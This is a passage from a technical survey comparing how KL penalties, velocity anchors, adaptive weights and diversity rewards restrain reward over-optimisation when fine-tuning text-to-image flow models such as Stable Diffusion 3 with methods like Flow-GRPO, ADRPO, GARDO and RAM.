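On PickScore, image quality stayed high without the penalty, which Liu and colleagues suspect is because PickScore overlaps with the other measures. But the unpenalised model produced a single style and nearly the same picture for every random seed, while the penalised model's pictures remained varied. Both runs used the same gradient estimator, so this comparison tests the penalty better than the DDPO and DPOK results did. Liu and colleagues showed the collapse only through sample pictures and published no diversity score, so the size of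 the effect is unknown.

### Is the penalty only a slower way of stopping early?

Liu and colleagues disagree with Black and colleagues, who suggested that a KL penalty may do no more than early stopping. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, a run with a suitable penalty took longer but reached the same reward as the unpenalised run and preserved image quality.

The GenEval rows don't prove this, even though both runs reached 0.95 and only the one with the KL penalty kept its image quality. The GenEval score has a ceiling, so an unpenalised run can stay near 0.95 for a long time while its images deteriorate. A fair comparison would use the first unpenalised checkpoint that reached 0.95. The table has one checkpoint per run, with no indication that the unpenalised one was the first to reach that score.

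However, early stopping and a KL penalty may still give somewhat different results. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) argue that only a small part of each Flow-GRPO update raises the reward, and that the rest is noise that pushes the model in random directions, such as toward a different style. Early stopping keeps all the drift accumulated by then, whereas a penalty keeps pulling the model back toward the base model.

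A simple calculation shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose each update moves the model by g toward higher reward and by d in a random direction that doesn't affect the reward. After 100 updates without a penalty, the model has moved 100g toward higher reward, and its average squared drift is 100d². If a penalty undoes 1% of the total displacement at each update, the movement toward higher reward levels off at the same 100g, but the average squared drift levels off at about 50d². The penalised run takes about 300 updates to get within 5% of its final reward.

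In this model, Liu and colleagues are right that the penalised run reaches the same reward more slowly and with less damage. But the penalty only halves the squared drift compared with stopping an unpenalised run at the right time. Its larger benefit is that timing matters less. After 1,000 updates, the squared drift is still 50d² with the penalty, but has reached 1,000d² without it. The gap in the GenEval rows may be due as much to stopping the unpenalised run too late as to the penalty itself.

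### Adv-GRPO and a weight that is hard to set

Liu and colleagues tuned β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training, settling on 0.04 or 0.01 depending on the task. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, call the penalty fragile because a large β holds back the reward and a small one doesn't prevent reward hacking. Their Flow-GRPO runs on Stable Diffusion 3 started from almost the same scores as Liu and colleagues' runs but ended very differently.

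| Run | Base model | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, PickScore | 21.72 | 23.41 | 23.31 |
| Mao and colleagues, PickScore | 21.70 | 22.82 | 21.84 |
| Liu and colleagues, text rendering | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Mao and colleagues, text rendering | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Mao and colleagues list their Flow-GRPO runs with a KL penalty separately, so their main runs were presumably unpenalised, though they aren't labelled that way. With the penalty, the model made an eighth of the unpenalised gain on PickScore and two thirds of it on text rendering. Mao and colleagues also report, with sample images, that the penalised pictures looked worse, which is odd for a model whose PickScore had barely changed.

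These results show that a badly chosen penalty can block most of the learning, but they don't rule out a penalty that works well. Mao and colleagues report one penalised result per reward and give neither the penalty's weight, β, nor the length of the run. Liu and colleagues had warned that the penalty slows training, so the penalised runs may have been too short.

The complaint about fragility has some basis in the algorithm, though. Flow-GRPO divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is like multiplying the reward by a scale λ that changes from group to group. Measured in reward points, the effective penalty weight is β times the standard deviation. Two images that score 22.0 and 22.1 get advantages of −1 and 1, the same as two that score 20 and 24, so the push toward the higher-scoring image is equally strong even though the difference in reward is 40 times smaller.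 As training makes the images for a prompt more alike, their scores get closer and the same β restrains the model less. A later section covers methods that vary the penalty during training.

Mao and colleagues' own method, Adv-GRPO, changes the reward model instead. They take it as a sign of hacking when the generated images start to score higher on average than a set of reference images, and the method then retrains PickScore to rate the references higher. Text rendering has no trainable reward model, so for that task they added a second reward for similarity to the references. Adv-GRPO almost matched unpenalised Flow-GRPO on PickScore and equalled it on text accuracy. Expert raters preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's for quality in 70% of comparisons after training on PickScore, and for aesthetics in 85% after training on the text reward.

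The references came from Qwen-Image, another generator, so Adv-GRPO had a source of good pictures that Flow-GRPO lacked. Mao and colleagues didn't measure diversity either.

### UniGRPO and the uneven penalty over time

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, attribute the problem to how the KL penalty is spread over the sampling run. They fine-tuned Bagel, a model that expands the prompt in writing before generating the image. They trained the writing and image generation together, using a reward for how well the image fits the prompt. This method raised their starting model's GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.90.

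They compared three versions of the image objective:

- **No penalty.** The reward on validation prompts rose and then fell, and the pictures became oversaturated, with unnatural textures.
- **The usual KL penalty on the latents.** The training reward was much lower, which they take as a sign that β was large enough. Grid-like artefacts still appeared by update 250, and they ended the run early.
- **An unweighted velocity penalty,** |v_tuned − v_base|² with the same weight at every time. Training was stable and the textures looked realistic.

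Their explanation is that the KL penalty almost vanishes at very noisy steps, so the optimizer can make large changes there without being penalized much. The formula above supports the claim that the penalty almost vanishes, because the factor t/(1 − t) is close to zero at the start of sampling.

UniGRPO's settings make the problem worse than in Flow-GRPO. The sampler adds noise in only three consecutive steps, chosen from the first five of 25, and the loss covers only those three. The steps are also spaced more closely near the noisy end. With the usual formula for that spacing, all five steps start before t = 0.07, and t/(1 − t) rises from about zero to 0.06 across them. This ratio is over four times as large at the fifth step as at the second, so a β large enough to restrain the earliest steps restrains the later ones much more. This could produce what Liu, Ye and colleagues saw, a model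 that had lost reward and was still free to change where the penalty was weakest.

That doesn't fully explain a grid, since fine texture forms late in sampling. The shared weights may explain the rest, because DRaFT showed that training on one part of the run changes the network's output everywhere, and neither penalty in UniGRPO covers the late steps. The unweighted version may simply have kept the whole network closer to the base model. The UniGRPO paper doesn't give the latent penalty's β, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength. Liu, Ye and colleagues also judged the three versions by reward curves and sample images, without measuring diversity.

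The unweighted penalty, which gives every time equal weight, isn't the path KL of any noisy sampler. For a given t, the memoryless σ gives the smallest KL weight, t/(1 − t), which exceeds any constant near the end of sampling. The penalty therefore loses both the guarantee about the divergence between finished images and the link to the tilted distribution. But it protects the early steps, as AIG and SQDF do by other means.

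### When the clip fails to stop an update

Some of the over-optimization that people blame on a missing or weak KL penalty may come from the clip. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. Liu, Ye and colleagues, who adopted its remedy, report that the ratios ρ in flow models tend to fall below 1 and that their spread varies during sampling.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the old model drew y = m_old + s · z, where z is Gaussian noise, and let Δ = m − m_old be the change in the mean since then. The log of the ratio is

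log ρ = z · Δ / s − |Δ|² / (2s²)

The z term averages to zero and the other term is always negative, so log ρ is negative on average, by an amount that depends on the noise level s. When an image has a positive advantage, the clip stops the update only once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. Because log ρ is shifted downward, ρ crosses that threshold less often, and the model keeps reinforcing steps it has already reinforced enough.

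The fix is to add |Δ|²/(2s²) back and multiply the result by s. This leaves z · Δ, which is centred on zero, so clipping again affects increases and decreases equally.

Repairing the clipping probably doesn't remove the need for some other restraint. UniGRPO's objective includes the repair, and the unpenalised run still ended in oversaturated pictures, though this supports the point only if that run used the repair too.

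### Artefacts without a penalty, and a less noisy update

McAllister and colleagues switched off the KL penalty in their main experiments because it can hide differences between algorithms. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and with their own method. The rewards were PickScore, a score from a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) for how well the image matches the prompt, and a combination of the two. Flow-GRPO reached a PickScore of 23.43, close to Liu and colleagues' 23.41.

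With the combined reward and no KL penalty, Flow-GRPO eventually produced grid-like artefacts that came and went during training. Liu, Ye and colleagues had seen similar artefacts with the penalty on, but the uneven penalty can't be the only cause if they also appear without it. In UniGRPO, the KL penalty may have failed to prevent, rather than caused, artefacts that Flow-GRPO tends to produce anyway.

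Finite Difference Flow Optimization replaces the random push at each step with a direction that favors the better of two images. The program starts two runs from the same noise and adds a little fresh noise along the way, so that the finished images x and x′ differ in detail. It then moves the velocity at every step of both runs toward

( r(x′) − r(x) ) · ( x′ − x )

which always points from the worse image to the better one. (The program also rescales this by the squared distance between the images.) McAllister and colleagues never saw grid artefacts with this method, even in equally long runs without a penalty. It also reached a given combined reward 5 to 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO, depending on how many sampling steps Flow-GRPO used.

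Flow-GRPO's sampler caused part of its trouble. It adds too much noise at some steps and gives the network blends of image and noise whose noise level doesn't quite match the timestep t. A better sampler alone raised prompt match on OneIG-Bench, an independent benchmark, from 71.1 to 76.7 after 200 rounds of training. Switching to the new update direction as well raised it to 82.1.

OneIG-Bench also measures diversity, which fell with all three rewards, fastest with PickScore and slowest with the prompt-match score. At equal reward, the less noisy update had lost about as much diversity as the other method. This counts against the idea, suggested by LOOP's results, that noise in the gradient estimate causes much of the lost diversity. It fits the older explanation that the unpenalised objective itself favors a narrow set of images.

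### Where the findings really conflict

The experiments with a KL penalty differ in more than their conclusions:

| Study | Reward | Steps in the loss | KL weight | Result with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GenEval, text rendering, PickScore | all 10 | 0.04 or 0.01 | almost the same reward, better quality or variety |
| Mao and colleagues | PickScore, text rendering | 2 of 10, from the noisier half | unstated | much lower reward |
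| Liu, Ye and colleagues | prompt match | 3 of 25, from the first five | unstated | lower reward, grid artefacts |

The most important difference in the table may be which steps the penalty covered. The penalty worked when it covered the whole run, including the late steps, where it is heaviest. If the penalised runs in the two unfavourable studies used the same steps as the rest of the training, the penalty covered only the noisy part of the run, where t/(1 − t) is small.

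The choice of reward explains another apparent conflict, over what the penalty protects. The GenEval and text-rendering rewards don't measure most of what makes a picture look good, so with them the penalty improves image quality. PickScore already measures much of that quality, so with it the penalty mainly preserves variety. A researcher who trains on PickScore and checks only other preference scores could easily conclude that the penalty is useless.

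Differences in β and training length could account for most of the gap in reward between Liu and colleagues' results and those of Mao and colleagues, but they don't show which penalty is best at a given reward. The evidence for an unweighted velocity penalty is one comparison with a KL penalty of unknown strength. The published GenEval scores also don't show that a penalised model beats the best unpenalised checkpoint. Liu and colleagues report that some prompts still led to reward hacking with the penalty on. McAllister and colleagues, whose method also works with a KL penalty, regard the best way to preserve variation as an open problem.

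## ADRPO and GARDO, which vary the penalty from sample to sample

Flow-GRPO uses one penalty weight for every image, whether the image is actually better or scores well only because of a flaw in the reward model. Two methods from 2025 vary the weight from image to image. ADRPO (adaptive divergence regularized policy optimization) lowers it for images that score well and raises it for images that score badly. GARDO (gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization) penalises only the images whose scores seem too high for their quality.

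### Why repeated reweighting collapses

ADRPO extends a method with a fixed penalty from *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025). (The first author is Jiajun Fan, whereas DPOK's is Ying Fan.) The method needs neither step probabilities nor reward gradients. The program makes images with the current model, blends them with fresh noise, and trains the network on the usual pretraining loss, weighted by the reward:

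exp(τ · r) · |v − u|²

Here u = image − noise is the pretraining target, and τ sets how strongly training favors high-reward images. Giving an image a weight of 2 is the same as including it twice in the training set. One round of perfect training therefore multiplies each image's probability by exp(τ · r), up to a constant, and the next round starts from the result.

This is the idealised training described earlier for DDPO, so after N rounds the model is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(Nτ), which shrinks toward zero as N grows. In the three-kind example with τ = 0.5, the share of C grows from 5% to 42% after two rounds, 89% after four and more than 99.9% after ten. Fan, Shen and colleagues prove that the model converges to producing only the image with the highest reward. With a smaller τ, the model still collapses to that image but takes more rounds.

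### What a velocity anchor guarantees

To prevent this, they add a velocity anchor, α · |v − v_base|², with the same weight at every time. They justify it with the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two models' images. This distance comes from pairing each image from one model with an image from the other, so that the average squared difference between partners is as small as possible, and taking the square root of that average. Their bound is

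(Wasserstein distance)² ≤ e^(2L) · average of ∫ |v_tuned − v_base|² dt

where L is the fastest rate at which the base velocity changes as the blend changes.

The bound comes from running both models from the same noise. A gap opens between the two blends because the networks predict different velocities. Once the blends differ, the base network's velocity also differs between them, which can enlarge the gap by a factor of at most e^L over the run. Squaring the final gap gives the right-hand side. Matching images by their starting noise is only one way to pair them, and the best pairing can't have a larger average squared gap.

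The unweighted anchor that UniGRPO later used therefore does have a guarantee, but it bounds the Wasserstein distance rather than the KL divergence. The Wasserstein distance is also more closely tied to variety, because it measures how far images have to move, and turning a varied population into copies of one picture moves nearly all of them. A model that drops half of the base model's images, by contrast, has a KL divergence of only 0.69. The bound is loose, however. L is large wherever a tiny shift in the noise changes the layout, and at L = 5 the factor e^(2L) is already about 22,000.

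Fan, Shen and colleagues tested the anchor on Stable Diffusion 3, using the CLIP similarity between image and prompt as the reward. They also added it to RAFT and ReFT, two other methods that retrain a model on its own better images. The base model had a CLIP score of 28.69 and a diversity of 4.78, where diversity is the average distance between the images' CLIP features.

| Method | CLIP score, no anchor | CLIP score, anchor | Diversity, no anchor | Diversity, anchor |
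|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted flow matching | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The anchor raised both numbers for all three methods. A penalty can't raise the maximum reward a model could reach, so the runs without one must have stopped below that maximum. They may have collapsed early onto mediocre images and then had nothing better to learn from. Each average covers only 64 images.

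Even this penalty varies in strength relative to the reward term. With the paper's settings of τ = 0.1 and α = 1, an image with a CLIP score of 28.7 gets a training weight of about 18, and one with a score of 35.5 gets about 35. Taken at face value, these weights mean the penalty is half as strong relative to the reward term at the end of training as at the start.

### ADRPO's formula

Later in 2025, an overlapping team made the variation deliberate. Fan, Wei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, replace the exponential weight with the advantage A, which is an image's reward minus the average for its prompt. They clip A to the range from −1 to 1. The loss for one image is

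A · |v − u|² + (β₀ − A) · |v − v_base|²

With β₀ = 1, the penalty weight runs from 0 for the best images to 2 for the worst. In the first term, a negative advantage pushes the velocity away from the bad image. Reward weighting uses an exponential weight, which is always positive, so the network imitates bad images less but never learns to avoid them.

Suppose two images for the same prompt have CLIP scores of 31.6 and 30.4. The average is 31.0, so the advantages are 0.6 and −0.6. The table gives the velocity that would minimise each image's loss on its own, as a shift from the base velocity in units of u − v_base. In the last column, the penalty weight stays at 1 for both images.

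| Image | Advantage | ADRPO's penalty weight | Shift under ADRPO | Shift with a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Worse | −0.6 | 1.6 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

Under ADRPO the two weights always add up to β₀, so the shift is A/β₀, and the push away from the worse image is as strong as the pull toward the better one. With a fixed penalty the push is four times as strong as the pull, and at A = −1 the loss has no minimum. Some of ADRPO's benefit may therefore come from limiting this push rather than from weakening the penalty on good images.

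### ADRPO on Stable Diffusion 3

Fan, Wei and colleagues trained on the CLIP score and used the other rewards only for evaluation. The DPO row gives results for a version of Diffusion-DPO adapted to flow models.

| Model | CLIP score | CLIP diversity | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 | 20.81 |
| RAFT | 29.35 | 1.85 | 4.54 | 0.22 | 19.21 |
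| DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 1.48 | 21.31 |
| Reward-weighted, fixed anchor | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 | 20.97 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 | 22.78 |

ADRPO has the highest value in every column. Its diversity is about the same as the base model's, given a standard error of about 0.5 on each figure. Its lead over DPO in diversity could also be due to chance, but its lead over the fixed anchor is about twice the combined standard error.

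The paper also plots reward against diversity and against Wasserstein divergence from the base model, using checkpoints saved throughout training with a single random seed. DPO kept moderate diversity but stopped gaining reward. The fixed-anchor method gained reward while its diversity fell sharply. ADRPO reached the highest reward without that drop in diversity and with little divergence. The plots don't compare different penalty weights, so a fixed anchor with a larger α might have done better than the one plotted.

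The image experiments also don't isolate the adaptive penalty, because the fixed-anchor method uses exponential weights while ADRPO uses advantages. In a closer test outside image generation, Fan, Wei and colleagues used GRPO to fine-tune a language model that answers questions about audio, once with a fixed β of 0.04 and once with an adaptive weight centred on 0.04. Accuracy was 74.2% with the fixed penalty and 76.0% with the adaptive one.

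### GARDO's gate, resets and diversity factor

*GARDO* starts from the fact that the tilted distribution doesn't distinguish between deserved and undeserved scores. If only undeserved scores cause reward hacking, only the images that receive them need a penalty. To find these images, the program calculates the share of the batch that each image beats on the trained reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other reward models, ImageReward and the aesthetic score.

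If an image beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, where 0.25 is the average of the last two. An image that beats 95%, 90% and 80% on the same three measures has an uncertainty of 0.10. GARDO applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty and doesn't penalize the rest. At β = 0.04, the average weight over the whole batch is therefore 0.004.

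The second part replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model after every 100 updates, or sooner if the KL term passes 0.0001. The reasoning is that the base model is usually worse than the model in training, so a constant penalty for moving away from it will eventually hold back improvement.

The third part rewards variety. For each image, GARDO finds the most similar image in the group, using features from an image network called DINOv3, and computes the cosine distance d between them. It then multiplies the advantage by d, but only if the advantage is positive, so a bad image can't gain by being unusual. If two near-duplicates and one unusual image all have an advantage of 1, with distances of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.25, their new advantages are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.25. The paper describes this as amplifying the advantage, but distances between images for one prompt are usually well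 below 1. As written, the formula shrinks every positive advantage, and shrinks those of near-duplicates most. (The next section covers rewards for diversity more generally.)

GARDO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. In Flow-GRPO, that division made the effective penalty weaker as images grew more alike. On text rendering without a penalty, removing the division alone raised diversity from 18.15 to 19.37, still well below the base model's 21.84.

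### What GARDO gained

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table leaves out ImageReward and the aesthetic score because the gate uses both, so they aren't fully independent checks. HPSv3 is a newer preference model, and diversity is the average distance between DINOv3 features of images generated from the same prompt. None of the rows divides by the standard deviation, except possibly GARDO's own.

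| Trained on | Method | Updates | Trained score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Base model | – | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text | No penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text | β = 0.01 for all images | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text | GARDO without diversity factor | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Text | GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
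| GenEval | No penalty | 2,000 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | β = 0.01 for all images | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO without diversity factor | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as the run without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. When trained on GenEval, it still ended with a lower HPSv3 score than the base model, so some reward hacking probably remained. The uniform penalty gave better held-out scores but a much lower score on the trained reward after the same number of updates. It may have needed more training. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, a uniform penalty also reached 0.95 on GenEval, with a PickScore about level with the base model's, so GARDO's clearest advantage is speed.

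The diversity factor accounted for much of the improvement. On GenEval, adding it raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95 and HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27 without changing the score used for training. The tables don't show the separate effects of the gate and the reference resets, so either one could account for the rest.

In a counting test, models did better with a weaker constraint than with a uniform penalty. A model trained with GARDO on prompts for one to nine objects drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% for training without a penalty, 9% for a uniform β of 0.04 and 1% for the base model.

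The GARDO paper also applies the method to DiffusionNFT, which trains the velocity on re-noised copies of finished images and needs no noisy sampler. After 400 updates on GenEval, the score was 0.95 and HPSv3 was 12.17, well above the base model. Diversity was 14.57, a third below the base model's but higher than the 11.78 of DiffusionNFT without a penalty. The diversity factor evidently preserves more variety under some training algorithms than others.

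### Centered reward distillation

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, combine a moving reference with a permanent anchor. Their method, CRD, begins with the formula for the tilted distribution q, rearranged as

r(x) = β · log( q(x)/b(x) ) + β · log Z

Z is unknown but the same for every image made for one prompt, so subtracting a group average from both sides removes it. CRD then trains the network until the differences in log ratio within a group match the differences in reward. Nobody can compute the log ratio exactly, so CRD estimates it from how much better the current network denoises an image than the reference network does.

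The reference in this ratio follows the current model slowly. To limit the total drift, CRD adds a second penalty that always refers to the base model:

β₀ · r · |v − v_guided|²

Here r is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and v_guided is the base model's velocity with a guidance weight of 3.5 (4.5 in the paper's form). CRD trains without guidance, but the base model makes much worse images that way, so anchoring to its plain velocity would pull the trained model toward those images. Anchoring to v_guided avoids this, but guidance makes the anchor's images less varied than the plain base model's.

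The penalty is multiplied by the reward, so it is strongest on the highest-scoring images, the opposite of ADRPO. Zhu and colleagues intend this to let the model change freely on low-scoring images while keeping it from exploiting flaws in the reward model on high-scoring ones. The table shows their results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with held-out scores on DrawBench prompts.

| Trained on | Method | Trained score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
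|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.274 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.253 |
| GenEval | CRD | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.284 |
| Text | Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| Text | DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| Text | CRD | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

CRD achieves about the same results as Flow-GRPO with a fixed penalty, and Zhu and colleagues report that it does so much faster. DiffusionNFT, which also uses a moving reference, had the best text accuracy but by far the worst held-out scores, even though Zhu and colleagues chose an early checkpoint for it. They published no diversity scores, and they acknowledge that training a model on its own images can make its output less varied.

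### When a high score is the symptom

ADRPO's rule is safe only if high-scoring images are usually good ones. Reward hacking breaks this assumption, because an image that exploits the reward model also gets a high advantage, and ADRPO then weakens the penalty on it. *GARDO* shows that such images occur. Some of the samples its gate selected scored high on the reward used in training and very low on the other reward models.

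ADRPO's own results show no sign of the problem, since the aesthetic score, ImageReward and PickScore all rose with the CLIP score. But Fan, Wei and colleagues trained their image model only on CLIP similarity, not on GenEval or text rendering, where unpenalised training does the most damage to the rest of the picture.

CRD's opposite rule has only modest support. Zhu and colleagues compared it with a constant anchor and found faster learning with little loss of quality, judging from reward curves and sample images. The two rules also differ in their average penalty. ADRPO's stays near β₀ throughout training because advantages average zero within a group, while CRD's grows as the model improves. With β₀ = 0.1, CRD's average penalty rises from 0.06 when the average reward is 0.6 to 0.09 when it is 0.9. Some of CRD's faster learning may come from the lower penalty early in training, which a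 simple schedule could provide without varying the penalty from image to image. None of these papers tests both rules with the same reward and training algorithm.

### When reward models agree and are wrong

GARDO's gate can detect an undeserved score only if the other reward models are sensitive to the defect, and often they aren't. In the defect test by Hong and colleagues, the aesthetic score did worse than chance and ImageReward only moderately better. The aesthetic score also rose while HPS training made pictures garish, so a gate based on it could let through the images it should stop.

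GARDO's main experiments avoid the hardest case, where the trained reward is itself a preference model. They train on text accuracy and GenEval, which ignore most of a picture's appearance, so a disagreement with ImageReward or the aesthetic score is informative. The paper also reports a run on FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv2, where GARDO had better held-out scores than Flow-GRPO with a penalty. But those scores come from preference models and CLIP-based measures, which may share HPSv2's errors.

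The gate can also miss a flaw that spreads to every image, because it only ranks images against others in the batch. If every image acquires the same blurry background, the rankings may not change. GARDO adjusts the share of images it penalises when the batch's average uncertainty reaches a new high or low, but this average can't show that disagreement has become more common. Under any reward model, an image beats about half of its batch on average, apart from ties, so the average uncertainty depends only on the number of ties. In practice, the gate penalised about 10% of images throughout training.

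### How far a moving reference can travel

Each penalty in GARDO limits the distance from the latest reference, and no term refers to the original base model. If training reached its optimum before every reset, each stage would multiply the image probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k stages the effective penalty weight would be β/k. This is the reweighting collapse, only slower. In the three-kind example, six stages at β = 3 give the same distribution as one stage at β = 0.5, with 89% of images of kind C. Zhu and colleagues call this accumulated tilting.

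GARDO's 2,000 updates on GenEval included at least 20 resets. A hundred updates probably don't reach the optimum, and the small KL threshold keeps each stage short. But the total divergence can grow quickly over many small stages, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Twenty equal moves in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.0001, give a total divergence of about 0.04, which is 400 times that of a single move.

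The measured drift in GARDO's text-rendering run was slow. Between 600 and 1,400 updates, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. The last three were still close to the base model's values. The same failure happened faster in CRD's ablation. When Zhu and colleagues let the reference follow the current model quickly, the reward rose sooner, but the divergence from the base model became large and unstable, and the pictures ended up as plain text on flat backgrounds.

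## Distributional Functional Rewards, which penalises change in the generated images themselves

A velocity anchor compares two networks' predictions for the same blend of image and noise. Passaro and colleagues object that this restrains how a model makes its images, while diversity and closeness to the base model are properties of the images themselves. In the extreme case of the one-pixel sampler, stepping up by 1 and then down by 1 gave a path KL of 1 but left the finished images unchanged.

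Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR) measures the generated images as a population and gives each image an extra reward, positive or negative, for its effect on that population. DFR can be added to most methods that train on scores, and Passaro and colleagues added it to one called RAM.

### RAM, adjoint matching without reward gradients

Adjoint matching needs the gradient of the reward, which GenEval and text-rendering accuracy don't have. Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, removed that requirement. Their method, RAM, makes an image with any sampler, scores it, blends it with fresh noise, and trains the network's velocity toward the target

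v_base + A · (u − v)

Here u = image − noise is the pretraining target, A is the image's advantage, and v is the current model's velocity, which the program treats as a constant. The target lies on the image's side of the base velocity for a good image and on the opposite side for a bad one. Because every target includes v_base, the velocity anchor is built in.

The formula comes from the adjoint matching target, which is the base velocity plus (1 − t)/t times the direction in which the expected reward rises at the blend x. Moving the blend changes how likely each finished image is, so this direction is also the average of r · ∇ₓ log p(image | x), the identity behind DDPO's policy gradient. For a flow model,

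∇ₓ log p(image | x) = ( t/(1 − t) ) · (u − v)

The two time factors cancel, which leaves r · (u − v). In practice, RAM replaces the reward r with the advantage.

Like Efficient Adjoint Matching, RAM blends finished images with fresh noise instead of storing a noisy sampling run. The blends are exactly right at the start of training and at the optimum, and approximate in between. Each image is generated and scored once, then used to make eight blends for training.

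The derivation leaves out one part of the adjoint state, the gradient of the remaining steering cost. Bergmeister and colleagues found that every way of estimating it was either too noisy or too expensive for images. Without it, RAM generally doesn't have the tilted distribution as its optimum, although the two agree when reward pressure is weak. In the two-noise example, exp(r) was 4 for a good image and 1 for a bad one, and the tilted distribution raised the share of good images from 50% to 80%. At t = 0, the velocity depends only on the model's average image, and RAM's condition for the share p of good images becomes

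p − 0.5 = log(4) · p · (1 − p)

which gives 76%. The shortfall is small here, but Passaro and colleagues consider the control-theory derivation poorly justified without the missing term. They treat RAM as a reward-weighted regression with a velocity anchor, much like the method that ADRPO extends.

Bergmeister and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The last two columns give scores on DrawBench prompts, where the base model has an ImageReward of 0.82 and a PickScore of 22.40.

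| Trained on | Method | Updates | Trained score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | over 5,000 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| GenEval | RAM | 270 | 0.97 | 1.19 | 22.52 |
| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 1,200 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| Text rendering | RAM | 60 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 21.83 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | over 3,000 | 23.31 | 1.28 | 23.53 |
| PickScore | RAM | 300 | 23.67 | 1.36 | 23.95 |

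RAM reached Flow-GRPO's best scores in 34 to 50 times fewer updates, and each update took about as much computing as one of Flow-GRPO's. Bergmeister and colleagues report no reward hacking, but on text rendering both held-out scores fell below the base model's. They say stopping earlier or using a smaller reward scale gives better pictures but less accurate text.

Their main results don't include diversity, but Passaro and colleagues measured it during their own RAM run on GenEval. After 30 updates, ImageReward on the test prompts had risen from 0.84 to 1.12, while DreamSim diversity had fallen by about two fifths, from 0.302 to 0.179. This loss occurred even with an anchor in place, and ImageReward, which was held out from training, didn't reveal it.

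### From a penalty on the population to a reward for each image

DFR adds a term to the KL-penalised objective:

average of r(x) under p − κ · R(p) − β · KL(p, b)

R(p) is a single number describing the whole population of images that the model makes for a prompt, such as how alike they are, and κ is its weight (λ in the DFR paper). R should be convex, meaning that a mixture of two populations never has a higher penalty than the average of their separate penalties. The objective then has a unique optimum.

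The argument that gave the tilted distribution also works here. If the model makes image x slightly more often, R(p) changes at some rate, called the first variation of R at x. Let e(x) be minus that rate, so that e(x) is positive if making more of x would lower the penalty. At the optimum, r(x) + κ · e(x) − β · log(p(x)/b(x)) must be the same for every image, which gives

p(x) = b(x) · exp( (r(x) + κ · e(x)) / β ) / Z

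This is the tilted distribution with an extra reward, e(x). Unlike an ordinary reward, e(x) depends on what else the model generates, so p appears on both sides of the equation and can't be calculated directly. The program instead estimates e(x) from the current model's images and updates the estimate as the model changes.

Training uses e(x) as an ordinary score and doesn't require a gradient through the network that compares the images, so DFR works with rewards such as GenEval.

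### Which of three images gains

For DreamSim diversity, R is half the average similarity between two images from the model. An image's extra reward is then the negative of its average similarity to the other images in its group.

Suppose three images have DreamSim features (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first two are duplicates and the third is unlike either. Each duplicate has similarities of 1 and 0 to the other two images, so its extra reward is −0.5. The third image has similarity 0 to both duplicates, so its extra reward is 0. Subtracting the group average, −0.33, leaves −0.17 for each duplicate and 0.33 for the third image. If all three are equally good, training favours the unusual one.

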